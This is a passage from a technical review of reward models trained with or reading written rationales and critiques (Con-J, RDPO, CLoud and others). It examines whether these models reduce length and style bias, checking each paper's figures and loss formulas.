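The same calculation suggests that Con-J judges quality less well than the version without rationales. The evidence from quality, $q$, is 0.55 for Con-J and 0.74 for the other version, which would correspond to accuracies of 63% and 68% on pairs of equal length. The difference may not be reliable, because the formula is a simplification and the published figures do not include the size of each group. But nothing in the figures suggests that Con-J's smaller length bias came from checking the mathematics better.

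One possible explanation is that training changed Con-J's judgments on ordinary answers less. The untrained model scored 63.4% on the full mathematics test, close to Con-J's accuracy here, although the bias experiment used filtered data. With the format cue, Con-J was clearly better than the untrained model on the unmodified test when up to 67% of the training pairs were biased, so it was still learning something useful. The paper gives no split by length for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether that model's weight was already about 0.20, in which case the rationales only prevented an increase, or was higher, in which case training with rationales reduced an existing bias.

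The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.33 also matter for real preference data. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the original pairs, and the appended text always makes it longer. A share $\gamma$ of modified pairs then raises the proportion of longer chosen answers to

$$\gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.33$, this is about 67%. In the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won in 56% to 63% of pairs, which would correspond to a $\gamma$ between 0.11 and 0.26. The benefit of rationales for verbosity was not significant at those levels. The comparison is rough, because a summary appended to a correct solution is a more uniform cue than natural variation in length, but the clearest evidence for rationales still comes from data with a stronger bias than those datasets had.

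### How much of the gain comes from the rationales

The version without rationales separates the effect of stating a verdict as text from the effect of the rationales. The accuracies on the original data, which had no planted cue, were as follows.

| | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
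| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Replacing the scalar model with a generative one without rationales raised accuracy by 3.2 points on creative writing and 1.6 on code, and lowered it by 0.7 on mathematics. Adding rationales lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on creative writing and 0.9 on code, and raised it by 0.9 on mathematics, but none of these three changes was significant. The one clear advantage over the scalar model, on creative writing, therefore does not come from rationales.

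In the planted-bias experiment, by contrast, the generative version with rationales does better at high levels of bias on the reversed test than the version without them, and this part of the gain comes from the rationales. It is harder to tell how much the generative form contributes on its own, because the paper plots the scalar model's results but does not discuss how they compare with those of the version without rationales, and does not split the scalar model's results by length.

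To find where Con-J's overall advantage over the scalar model came from, the researchers looked at the pairs on which the two models disagreed in the reversed format test at $\gamma = 0.33$. The untrained base model was right on 85.6% of the pairs that only Con-J got right, and on 49.8% of those that only the scalar model got right. Con-J therefore seems to have inherited much of its resistance to the cue from the base model. But some difference between these figures is to be expected anyway, because Con-J makes its judgments in the same way as the base model and is likely to get the same pairs right.

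Different training settings further complicate the comparison. The scalar model had a peak learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 18 times Con-J's, and a batch size of 128 rather than Con-J's 24. Ye and colleagues took these values from common practice for models of this size. But a lower learning rate can keep a model closer to its starting point, which may have protected Con-J from the bias regardless of how it expressed its verdict.

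The comparison between the two versions of Con-J is cleaner, but the versions differ both in whether they were trained with written reasons and in whether they write reasons before giving a verdict. The comparison therefore covers only two of the four possible combinations. Asking the version trained with reasons for an immediate verdict on the reversed test would have been a simple way to add a third.

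Ye and colleagues suggest that writing before the verdict helps little on this data because the answers already contain the steps of the solution. This could explain why rationales did not raise accuracy on the original data, but it does not rule out an effect on the reversed test, where writing about the calculation could draw a model's attention away from the cue. The experiment also lacked a control with mismatched rationales.

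### Two theoretical arguments for robustness

Ye and colleagues offer two reasons to expect Con-J to resist bias, and only one of them concerns rationales. It starts from the fact that a model that writes a rationale first reaches its verdict by way of that rationale:

$$P(v \mid p) = \sum_r P(v \mid r, p)\,P(r \mid p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with both answers. The researchers argue that having the model predict the rationale as well as the verdict spreads any bias in the data over both and keeps the model from fitting the verdict too closely.

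The published version drops the assumption in the 2024 preprint that rationales are less affected by bias, and keeps only the more general claim about a regularizing effect. It also corrects the loss, which had treated the verdict as if it did not depend on the rationale. The corrected loss is

$$-\log P(v \mid r, p) - \log P(r \mid p)$$

This is the negative log-probability of the whole judgment. It contains nothing that favors a rationale about correctness over one about length.

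A bias can affect a model's verdicts entirely through the rationales it writes. Suppose a model praises the more detailed answer in 60% of its rationales and picks the longer answer in 95% of those cases. In the other 40%, it discusses errors and picks the longer answer half the time. Overall, it picks the longer answer in 77% of pairs. If training on biased labels raises the share of rationales that praise detail to 80%, the total rises to 86%, even though the rates for the two kinds of rationale stay at 95% and 50%.

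Con-J's procedure makes this possible, because a rationale counts as correct when its verdict matches the label, and the hints prompt the model to argue for a specified verdict. In one published example, Con-J's rationale does praise the more detailed of two date calculations. In the planted-bias experiment, by contrast, a rationale that identified the mathematical error always supported the right verdict, so the model could match every label without praising length. These conditions are close to the best case for rationales, and real preference data will often be less favorable.

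The argument also fits Con-J's training method poorly. The loss above comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Con-J's training gives this loss a weight of only one millionth, and nearly all of the learning comes from comparing correct judgments with incorrect ones. A version trained on imitation alone reached 64.2% on mathematics, barely above the untrained model's 63.4%. The regularizing effect may also exist under the comparison loss, but the derivation does not cover that case.

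The other argument is about the base model. Ye and colleagues treat training as if it minimized

$$\ell_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\theta_0$ for their starting values, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the pull back toward the start. They assume that some ideal set of weights always makes true judgments and that a pretrained language model is closer to it than a random one. A scalar reward model has a randomly initialized final layer, so a pull toward its starting point helps less.

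This could explain why the generative form helps, but it applies equally to the version without rationales. It also requires the base model to be less biased than the data. Suppose the data alone would push a single weight on length to 1, and the two terms are equally strong. The weight then ends up halfway between 1 and its starting value, so a base model that starts at 0 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.9. In the second case, staying close to the base model would have preserved most of the bias. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the same tendency could also make it harder to teach Con-J values that differ fundamentally from those of the base model.

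Mathematics is a favorable setting for this argument too, because a base model can often work out whether 96 / 16 is 5 or 6 without relying on style. It has less to go on when judging which of two essays or travel plans is better, so its own bias toward detail may matter more. The bias experiment did not include the creative writing data, where the same method could have tested this. It also had no cue for a confident tone.

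### Verdicts that do not follow from the rationale

If rationales protect against bias, the verdict should depend on what the rationale says. To examine this, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the rationales in Con-J's mathematics judgments at six points in training, from 2,000 to 64,000 judgment pairs. GPT-4o scored each rationale's correctness from 1 to 5 and its consistency with the verdict from 1 to 3. As Con-J's verdicts became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts.

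Six graduate students rated judgments on 100 test problems and found the same pattern. The average correctness of the rationales was 2.95 for the untrained model and 3.47 for Con-J, while consistency fell very slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87. Most rationales still supported their verdicts. GPT-4o may miss some of the inconsistency, since its consistency ratings were always higher than the students' when the two differed.

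Rationales that take no side are more typical than outright contradictions. In one problem, soldiers building a 2,000-meter line average 350 meters a day for the first three days, so they must average 475 meters a day over the last two. One answer gives 475, and the other gives 700 because of a subtraction error. Con-J picked the right answer, but its rationale described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and the right one as correct and slightly simpler. It never mentioned the subtraction error, which should have decided the choice. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for correct verdicts like this one that come with unsound reasoning.

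The researchers suspect that the verdicts improve faster than the rationales because the labels only concern the verdict. This fits the way the loss divides into two parts. When a rationale clearly favors one answer, the model has little left to learn about the verdict, but when the rationale is neutral, the model can still lower the loss by adjusting the verdict directly, as the version without rationales does. Length could then influence the verdict without appearing in the rationale.

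Con-J's verdicts were right in only 59.9% of the cases with low consistency scores, compared with 85.0% overall. The neutral rationales therefore tend to occur on pairs that Con-J is more likely to misjudge, where a bias can also affect the outcome most. The study does not report whether Con-J chose the longer answer more often in these cases. That would be a useful test, because a model could give sound rationales on easy pairs and still rely on length when its rationale favors neither answer.

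A small follow-up experiment suggests that training on better rationales improves accuracy somewhat. The researchers trained one model on 3,181 examples in which GPT-4o gave full marks to the rationale for the correct judgment, and another on the same number of examples with lower marks. The first reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. But the two groups contained different problems, and the base model probably writes its best rationales on the easier ones, so the difference may partly reflect the problems themselves. The researchers did not run the bias test on either model.

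## Adding reasons to direct preference optimization: shorter outputs and their causes

The largest drop in output length attributed to rationales comes from a 2024 experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO). Just and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs alone and another on the same pairs with written rationales added. On one dataset, the average answer was 2,021 characters without rationales and 364 with them. On another, it was 2,066 without and 1,299 with. The abstract describes this as a reduction in verbosity bias, but other figures in the paper cast doubt on that interpretation, especially for the larger drop.

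### The reward inside the language model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it does have an implicit reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the goal is a language model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from a frozen copy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, KL measures how far the probabilities of the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the cost of that difference. The best possible $\pi$ multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

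$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores. An answer's implied reward therefore measures how much more probable training has made it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the implied rewards are +1 and −1, which give the correct label a probability of 0.88.

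RDPO, the version with rationales, also trains the model to predict the stored rationale from the prompt and both answers, with a weight of $\gamma$ on this objective. In most of the experiments, the same model had written those rationales before training, with the preference label included in its input.

The rationale term can easily outweigh the preference term. The preference term gives each token of the two answers a weight of $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value, this is 0.05 at the start of training. The rationale term gives each rationale token a weight of $\gamma$, which was 2 in the main experiments. If the code follows the published formula, a rationale token counts 40 times as much as an answer token. RDPO then mostly trains the model to write short comparisons, which could affect how it writes everything else.

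### What the theorem requires

Just and colleagues support their method with a bound on generalization error, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data from the same source. Let $Z$ be the label, $S$ the prompt with both answers, and $\theta$ the trained weights. $I(\theta; Z)$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the labels. Apart from a square root and some shared constants, the two bounds are

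$$\text{labels only: } I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta; S \mid Z) \qquad\quad \text{with rationales: } I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta$$

The idea is that a model trained on labels alone may memorize incidental details of the prompts and answers, which do not help on new data. A rationale lets it learn the label more directly, so it memorizes less and needs fewer examples. This requires that the label be nearly deducible from the rationale, that the rationale contain little beyond the label (a small $\eta$), and that the model learn little from the prompt and answers beyond what the label and rationale provide (a small $\delta$).

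The requirement of a small $\eta$ fits poorly with the case for rationales. A label carries at most one bit of information. If a rationale could be any of 1,000 equally likely texts for a given label, it carries about 10 bits more. A rationale that identifies a particular arithmetic error adds information in this way, whereas "the preferred answer is clearer", repeated for every pair, adds none and so would meet the condition perfectly. The bound could still favor specific rationales if label-only training memorizes even more information than they contain, but the theorem does not show this.

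The theorem also concerns a model that reads the rationale when it predicts the label, whereas an RDPO model learns to write rationales and has none to read when it assigns its implied reward to a new answer. Just and colleagues describe their justification for the condition on $\delta$ as partial and leave an analysis of specific algorithms to others. The result does not cover bias either. It defines generalization as performance on new data from the same source, which would have the same length imbalance, so a model that had learned to rely on length would still generalize well.

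The paper's other result, that rationales help when they add information about the label, doesn't address bias either. Rationales add the most information when they always support the labeled answer, and a rationale written with knowledge of the label will nearly always support that answer, whatever its reasoning.

### The larger drop came where chosen answers were shorter

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO or RDPO on up to 12,000 pairs from either Orca DPO Pairs or UltraFeedback. They tested each model on 512 held-out prompts from the same dataset.

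| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Outputs after DPO | Outputs after RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The paper gives the dataset lengths in characters but doesn't state a unit for the output lengths, which are almost certainly in characters too. Two of the RDPO answers it prints in full are about 420 and 180 characters long, which fits an average of 364 characters. An average of 364 tokens would be roughly 1,500 characters.

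The drop in output length was 37% on UltraFeedback, where the chosen answers were 16% longer than the rejected ones, and 82% on Orca, where they were 20% shorter. If the rationales had worked by correcting a preference for long answers that DPO learned from the labels, the drop should have been larger on UltraFeedback. The Orca labels favored shorter answers on average, so they had no obvious length bias to correct. The RDPO model also wrote less than half as much as the average chosen answer.

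The UltraFeedback result is easier to reconcile with a correction of length bias, because the RDPO outputs are almost exactly as long as the chosen answers. Just and colleagues contrast the datasets when they suggest that DPO's falling win rate on UltraFeedback may come from overfitting and exploiting length, but they do not do so when they discuss output lengths.

### Why plain DPO wrote so much

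The difference on Orca looks large partly because plain DPO produced answers 2.6 times as long as the chosen ones. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO encourages verbosity when chosen answers are systematically longer than rejected ones. Orca's chosen answers are not longer on average. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) also attributes long outputs to correlations in the data, but adds that DPO's optimization may contribute.

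*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) provides some evidence for a cause of that kind. It plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs against the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss was large when the chosen answer was longer and small when it was shorter. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs with longer chosen answers, making those answers more probable and the shorter rejected ones less probable.

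Log-probabilities add up over tokens, which could explain this imbalance. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.1 relative to the frozen copy. A chosen answer of 400 tokens has lost 40, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has lost 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward of the chosen answer is lower by 2, and the loss is 2.13. If the lengths are swapped, the chosen answer leads by 2 and the loss is only 0.13. The implied reward in this example favors short answers, but training mostly pushes to make long answers more probable because the loss is larger when the chosen answer is the long one. A model can therefore produce long outputs even when its implied reward favors short ones.

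It is unclear whether this happened on Orca. The chosen answers were shorter on average, but in many individual pairs the chosen answer could have been the longer one. Just et al. do not report how many such pairs there were or how the loss varied with length.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that correcting for style can lengthen outputs. In its experiments, the chosen answers followed a short template and the rejected ones were long and free-form. Ordinary DPO moved the model toward 15-word answers, while the version designed to ignore style produced 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at its last. Some of the extra text was useful, because on the questions that only this version answered correctly, the recalled material typically contained the answer. Judging the two methods by output length alone would have wrongly identified ordinary DPO as the less biased one.

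In the Orca experiment, much of DPO's extra text seems to have been useless. One prompt quotes somebody who has decided to live in Finland for a semester and asks where the narrator is likely to be in a few months. The DPO model answers correctly in its first sentence, then gives advice on long-distance relationships and repeats the answer twice, and the printed excerpt cuts off before the response ends. The RDPO model answers in two sentences. The DPO model's extra length here could just as easily come from no longer tending to stop after answering as from a learned preference for longer answers.

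### Why the answers after RDPO were short

The content of the rationales is one likely cause of the shorter outputs. Just and colleagues generated general rationales, which give a high-level reason, and detailed ones, which refer to specifics. All three general rationales printed in the paper give excess content as the reason for rejecting an answer. One cites an explanation that the task did not require, another "unnecessary details", and the third "excessive detail". For one of these pairs, the detailed rationale contradicts the general one. The researchers also name conciseness among the features that general rationales share.

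Rationales like these could have taught the model to prefer short answers for their own sake, which would be a length bias in the other direction, or to answer only what the prompt asks, which would be better on many Orca prompts. The printed examples include tasks with short correct answers, such as extracting facts in a fixed format or adding up salaries. When a prompt asked for a tweet expressing one sentiment, the DPO model wrote tweets for every sentiment, while the RDPO model wrote only the one requested. The RDPO model could still write at length when the task required it. When asked for a news article, it wrote about as much as the DPO model.

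Training on short rationales may also have shortened the RDPO model's outputs. The three general rationales in the paper average 367 characters (312, 352 and 438), close to the model's average output of 364 on Orca, though with only three examples the match could be a coincidence. The detailed rationales are about 600 characters each, and the paper does not say which kind was used to train the model in the length comparison. Learning to write rationales cannot by itself have determined output length, because the UltraFeedback model learned to write them too and still averaged 1,299 characters. But RDPO adds a large amount of short prose to the training text and DPO adds none, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the rationales' content.

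The win rates also don't show whether the shorter answers were better. On Orca, the RDPO model won more than 66% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, while DPO levelled off at around 60%. RDPO reached that level with 3,000 pairs instead of 9,000. In direct comparisons, RDPO beat DPO more than 60% of the time on both datasets. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and was prompted to choose the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". That instruction gives the shorter answers a considerable advantage when the other model's are more than five times as long. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with answers of similar length or with a prompt that left out concision.

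They also suggest that shorter answers contain fewer hallucinations. They tested this on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by counting answers that exactly matched the reference, a measure that does not depend on the judge. RDPO scored 35.7% against DPO's 34.9% after training on Orca, and 33.1% against 31.5% after UltraFeedback. Both gains are small, and the smaller one, on Orca, came with the much larger drop in length, which is the reverse of what we would expect if shortening answers reduced hallucinations. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer because of its wording, so a more direct style could raise the score even if the answers were no more accurate.

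### On AlpacaEval, the difference in length almost disappears

Just and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models on the Orca pairs and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. The average lengths were as follows.

| Base model | Before preference training | After DPO | After RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 1,632 | 1,627 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 1,759 | 1,750 |

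The rationales shortened the average answer by 5 characters for Mistral and 9 for Llama, a word or two. As the paper notes, the RDPO models write less than the original models and win more often, but labels alone account for 44 characters of Mistral's 49-character reduction and 140 of Llama's 149. One would expect labels to shorten answers, since the chosen answer in the training pairs is usually the shorter one.

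Mistral with Orca pairs is the same combination that gave the fivefold difference on Orca's own prompts. If the rationales had changed the model's general tendency toward length, some of that change should have carried over to AlpacaEval, whose instructions are more open-ended. The effect evidently depends on the prompts or on details of the training runs. Orca's prompts may lead models trained with plain DPO to ramble in a way that AlpacaEval's do not. The two sets of runs may also have differed in their preparation. For example, the description of the AlpacaEval runs does not mention the initial fine-tuning on chosen answers.

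On AlpacaEval, RDPO achieved higher ordinary and length-controlled win rates than DPO for both base models. The outputs were almost equally long, so the judge's bias toward length cannot explain the gain. Formatting or a more confident tone still could, but the researchers measured neither. The clearest advantage of rationales in this study is higher judged quality at about the same length, with no sign that the improvement depended on removing a length bias.

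### Shuffled and reversed rationales

Unlike the Con-J experiment, this one included a control with mismatched rationales. The researchers shuffled the detailed rationales among the Orca pairs, and a model trained on these won fewer than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales, which won 99%. In another test, they negated the general rationales so that each one contradicted its label. A model trained on these won 10% of comparisons and lost 87%.

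The content of the rationales clearly matters, but the shuffled result is too extreme to show why the real ones help. If irrelevant rationales merely failed to help, the model trained on them should have done about as well as plain DPO, which won roughly 40% of its comparisons with RDPO. The shuffled model did far worse, so the irrelevant rationales must have harmed it, as one would expect when a heavily weighted rationale term trains a model to write text unrelated to its prompt. A gentler control would pair each answer with a plausible but uninformative reason, such as a general statement that the chosen answer is more helpful.

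The paper does not report output lengths for the models trained on shuffled and reversed rationales, which would have helped explain the shorter outputs. If the model trained on shuffled rationales also wrote short answers, practice at writing short paragraphs would be enough to explain them. If the model trained on reversed rationales wrote long answers, the attitude toward concision expressed in the rationales would be the more likely cause.

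Comparing general and detailed rationales gives a weaker hint. General ones improved the win rate against the starting model sooner, and Just and colleagues suggest that their common themes of "clarity, conciseness, directness" are easier to learn and transfer. Zephyr-7B-Beta, another model of the same size, won 55% to 58% of comparisons with DPO when trained on general rationales, but only 48% to 51% when trained on detailed ones. Mistral's base and instruction-tuned models won between 55% and 66% with either kind. Changing $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 made little difference for any of the three models.

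The benefit therefore seems to come at least partly from a general lesson about good style, and less from learning why one answer in a particular pair was preferred. This makes the result weaker evidence for the main argument for rationales, which is that they show the model which difference between two answers mattered. Such a lesson can reduce verbosity if the rationales favor concision, and can presumably increase it if they favor detail.

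The source of the rationales mattered less than their content. The researchers had Mistral, Llama 3 and the smaller Phi-3-Mini write rationales for the same pairs, then trained Mistral and Llama on each set. Every combination beat DPO, and models did slightly better when they learned from their own rationales.

### From output length to the implied reward

Output length is only indirect evidence of how a reward model scores length. It is especially weak evidence in DPO, because the loss depends on the gap between two answers and doesn't specify how the probabilities of other outputs should change. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes how DPO can lower the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. If the frozen copy gives both answers a log-probability of −100, and training moves the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −140, then with $\beta = 0.1$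 the implied reward favors the chosen answer by 3, and the correct label gets a probability of 0.95. But both answers are now less probable, so the model must be more likely to write something else. Those other outputs could be much longer or much shorter than either answer without changing the implied reward for this pair.

The rationale term further weakens the link between output length and the reward. It changes the model's probabilities through text that is neither the chosen nor the rejected answer, so outputs can become shorter even if the model ranks long and short answers as before. A large and consistent change in output length is a good reason to examine the reward, but it does not show whether the reward changed or in which direction.

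Researchers could test the implied reward directly using the models Just and colleagues trained. For each held-out pair, they would calculate how much more probable training had made each answer and count the pair as correct if the chosen answer gained more. Splitting that accuracy by length would show whether rationales had changed the weight on length. The paper does not include this test or any measure of how the implied reward treats formatting or confidence.

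The abstract of the paper's revised version, whose title ends in "for Direct Preference Alignment", no longer lists reduced verbosity among the benefits. No replication of the length result seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence is still limited to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on at most 12,000 pairs. The one large effect, on Orca's prompts, nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval.

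## Reward models that read or write a critique before scoring

The models that Just and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization learned from rationales but had none to read when they ranked new answers. Other reward models use a written critique whenever they score an answer. Some get the critique from a separate language model, and others write it themselves.

A critique can help a reward model through training or when the model scores an answer, and most published comparisons change both at once. Turning the critique on and off in a model with fixed weights isolates its effect at scoring time. Removing the critique from a model trained with one would have isolated the effect of training, but neither of the main 2024 studies of these models did this.

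### Why RewardBench's Chat Hard set is indirect evidence on style

Researchers often test these models on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs in four categories. The Chat Hard category comes closest to testing for style bias. Its 456 pairs include trick questions in which the rejected answer looks attractive but follows the instruction less well.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary, the chosen answer is one plain sentence, and the rejected answer is a polished essay. A reward model that has become better at checking instructions will get this pair right even if its bias toward polish is unchanged. So will one that gives long answers lower scores. RM-Bench can distinguish these two models because it repeats each comparison with the styles reversed, whereas Chat Hard has only one version of each pair.

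Overall RewardBench scores are even less informative about style. In a comparison in *Think Twice* (2025), the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest RewardBench score, 95.1, but reached only 70.9 on RM-Bench. A 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in two rounds scored 92.1 on RewardBench and 85.9 on RM-Bench. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that reward models that learn several objectives at once tend to do poorly on RM-Bench's easy and normal comparisons, although their RewardBench scores and hard accuracy are not among the worst.

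### Scalar models that read another model's critique

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye and colleagues (not the Con-J team) started with 5,000 preference pairs, each labeled by one human annotator. In 86.6% of the pairs, the annotator considered the chosen answer only slightly better. The researchers added short critiques of each answer's helpfulness and correctness, then trained each scalar model for one pass through the data. The same language model wrote the critiques for training and testing.

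The baseline used the same base model and the same pairs, but no critiques in training or testing. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with six critique writers and three base models. Of the base models, only Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category, then on Chat Hard.

| Critique writer | LLaMA2-7B base | Command-35B base | Command R (35B) |
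|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% / 64.3% | 24.9% / 69.3% | 38.5% / 73.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7% / 49.3% | 26.8% / 69.5% | 33.5% / 71.7% |
| Command R | 21.5% / 65.6% | 28.2% / 66.7% | 34.9% / 75.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 21.5% / 67.3% | 29.9% / 68.6% | 27.1% / 72.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 20.6% / 65.6% | 28.5% / 67.3% | 36.0% / 75.4% |
| Command R+ | 19.3% / 69.5% | 30.7% / 71.5% | 30.7% / 77.0% |
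| GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5% / 70.0% | 38.3% / 79.6% | 38.0% / 82.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on Chat Hard by 6 to 10 points, and Command R+'s by 2 to 5. Critiques from the other four models made little consistent difference, and those from the weakest lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy by 15 points. With 456 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. Critiques seem to help mainly when a strong model writes them, but the reward model then also receives the strong model's assessment of every answer it scores, which the baseline does not.

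The Chat scores make the Chat Hard scores difficult to interpret. The baseline's 20% on ordinary chat and 64% on trick questions are a strange combination, but the columns are not swapped. The published Chat Hard value of 0.7149, for instance, equals 326 out of 456 pairs, and no whole number of Chat's 358 pairs gives the same value. Guessing would score about 50% on Chat, so something about the better answers there must have lowered their scores. A plausible cause is a preference for shorter or plainer text, the opposite of the usual style bias. This preference would also raise accuracy on Chat Hard, so it may explain part of the baseline's 64%.

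GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the accuracy of the reward model built on Command-35B by 13 points on Chat and 10 on Chat Hard. A change in style preference alone would probably have moved the two scores in opposite directions, so these critiques must have improved the model's judgments. For the Command R model, critiques from Command R+ raised Chat Hard by 3 points but lowered Chat by 8, which looks more like a shift toward preferring plainer answers. Critiques from every writer also lowered the Command R model's accuracy in the other two categories, safety and reasoning.

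As the training set grew, accuracy on Chat rose, reaching 91% with 10,000 pairs, while accuracy on Chat Hard fell. This would happen if the models were learning that fuller, more polished answers usually win. The fall was smaller with critiques from Command R+ than without them, which Ye and colleagues interpret as robustness to adversarial examples. This is the study's best sign that critiques limit the growth of a style bias, but the researchers did not split accuracy by length or vary style separately from quality.

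They also ran a test without training a reward model. Command R+ scored each test answer from 0 to 10, once immediately and once after writing a critique. With the critique, its accuracy rose from 28% to 36% on Chat Hard and from 7% to 37% on reasoning. The weights were the same both times, so the gain came from having a critique when judging. However, the judge often gave both answers in a pair the same score, which counted as an error, and the critiques spread the scores out. Some of the gain on Chat Hard may therefore come from fewer ties rather than less bias toward style.

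### Critique-out-Loud: a model that writes its own critique

Having a second model critique every answer takes a lot of compute. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called CLoud that writes its own critique of a single answer and then gives the answer a numerical score. It keeps the language model's original output layer for writing the critique and adds a new layer for the score.

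They took prompts from two public datasets, sampled two answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct choose the better one and write a critique of both. CLoud first learns to imitate these critiques. It then writes its own critique of every training answer, and these replace the larger model's critiques for the last stage, in which the model learns to score and keeps practicing critiques. For a chosen answer $A$ and a rejected answer $B$ with critiques $c_A$ and $c_B$, the loss is

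$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A, c_A) - r(B, c_B)\big) - \lambda\big[\log \pi(c_A \mid A) + \log \pi(c_B \mid B)\big]$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the text of a critique, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the writing task. The prompt is part of the input throughout. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques as extra input. The second term makes both critiques more likely whether or not they led to the right scores. Con-J's training, by contrast, favors rationales that come with correct verdicts.

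*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds such a filter to a similar design. The model gives each critique it writes a provisional score, and the method keeps only critiques whose scores agree with the human preference label. It therefore doesn't need a larger model to write critiques. But if the labels are biased, the filter would keep biased critiques, as would also happen with Con-J.

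Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with a scalar model trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs, and tuned the training settings of both. CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher with 70 billion, and it was ahead in every category. On Chat Hard, the smaller CLoud model scored in the mid-40s, so it picked the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs despite its critiques. The larger one scored in the high 50s. Both Chat Hard scores are approximate because the paper shows them only in plots.

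This comparison controls for the base model and the data better than most, but CLoud also learned from critiques by a 405-billion-parameter model, had an extra training stage, and wrote a critique before each score. The scalar model's learning rate was also five times CLoud's in the best settings, so CLoud may have stayed closer to its base model. The same problem affects the comparison between Con-J and its scalar baseline.

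The researchers also trained a version of each model whose scoring layer learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques, but at test time each model had to use its own. Average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model, to about a point below the scalar model without critiques. The larger model lost 3.03 points but stayed ahead of its scalar baseline. Accuracy probably fell because the scoring layer had learned to rely on accurate critiques and then had to work with worse ones.

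Sampling more critiques when scoring an answer helped very little. Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques per answer raised accuracy by at most 0.70 points on reasoning and did not improve it on Chat Hard.

The instructions for the 405-billion-parameter model were to consider whether an answer was concise, but also to identify missing information. In one printed example, about a strategy game, the smaller CLoud model's critiques describe two paragraphs of the shorter answer as unnecessary and the longer answer as needing more detail, and the model scores the longer answer higher. The longer answer is also labeled better, so the example doesn't show a wrong judgment. But an instruction to consider conciseness evidently does not guarantee that a critique will count length against an answer.

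The score also doesn't have to follow from the critique. In another example, the problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. CLoud's critique of a solution that gives −1 describes the result as valid and doesn't identify the algebra error. Its critique of the correct solution consists mostly of requests for more explanation. CLoud still scores the correct solution higher, presumably because the scoring layer takes the answers as input as well as the critiques. A length bias could therefore bypass the critique, just as it could bypass Con-J's rationales.

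Ankner and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each of the 500 demanding questions in ArenaHard. CLoud's choices had a higher win rate than the scalar model's, by 1.84 percentage points with 8-billion-parameter reward models and by 0.89 points with 70-billion-parameter ones. The judge was the same 405-billion-parameter model that had labeled the training pairs, so any bias CLoud had learned from those labels would also raise its win rate. The researchers did not report how long the chosen answers were.

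### Switching reasoning on and off

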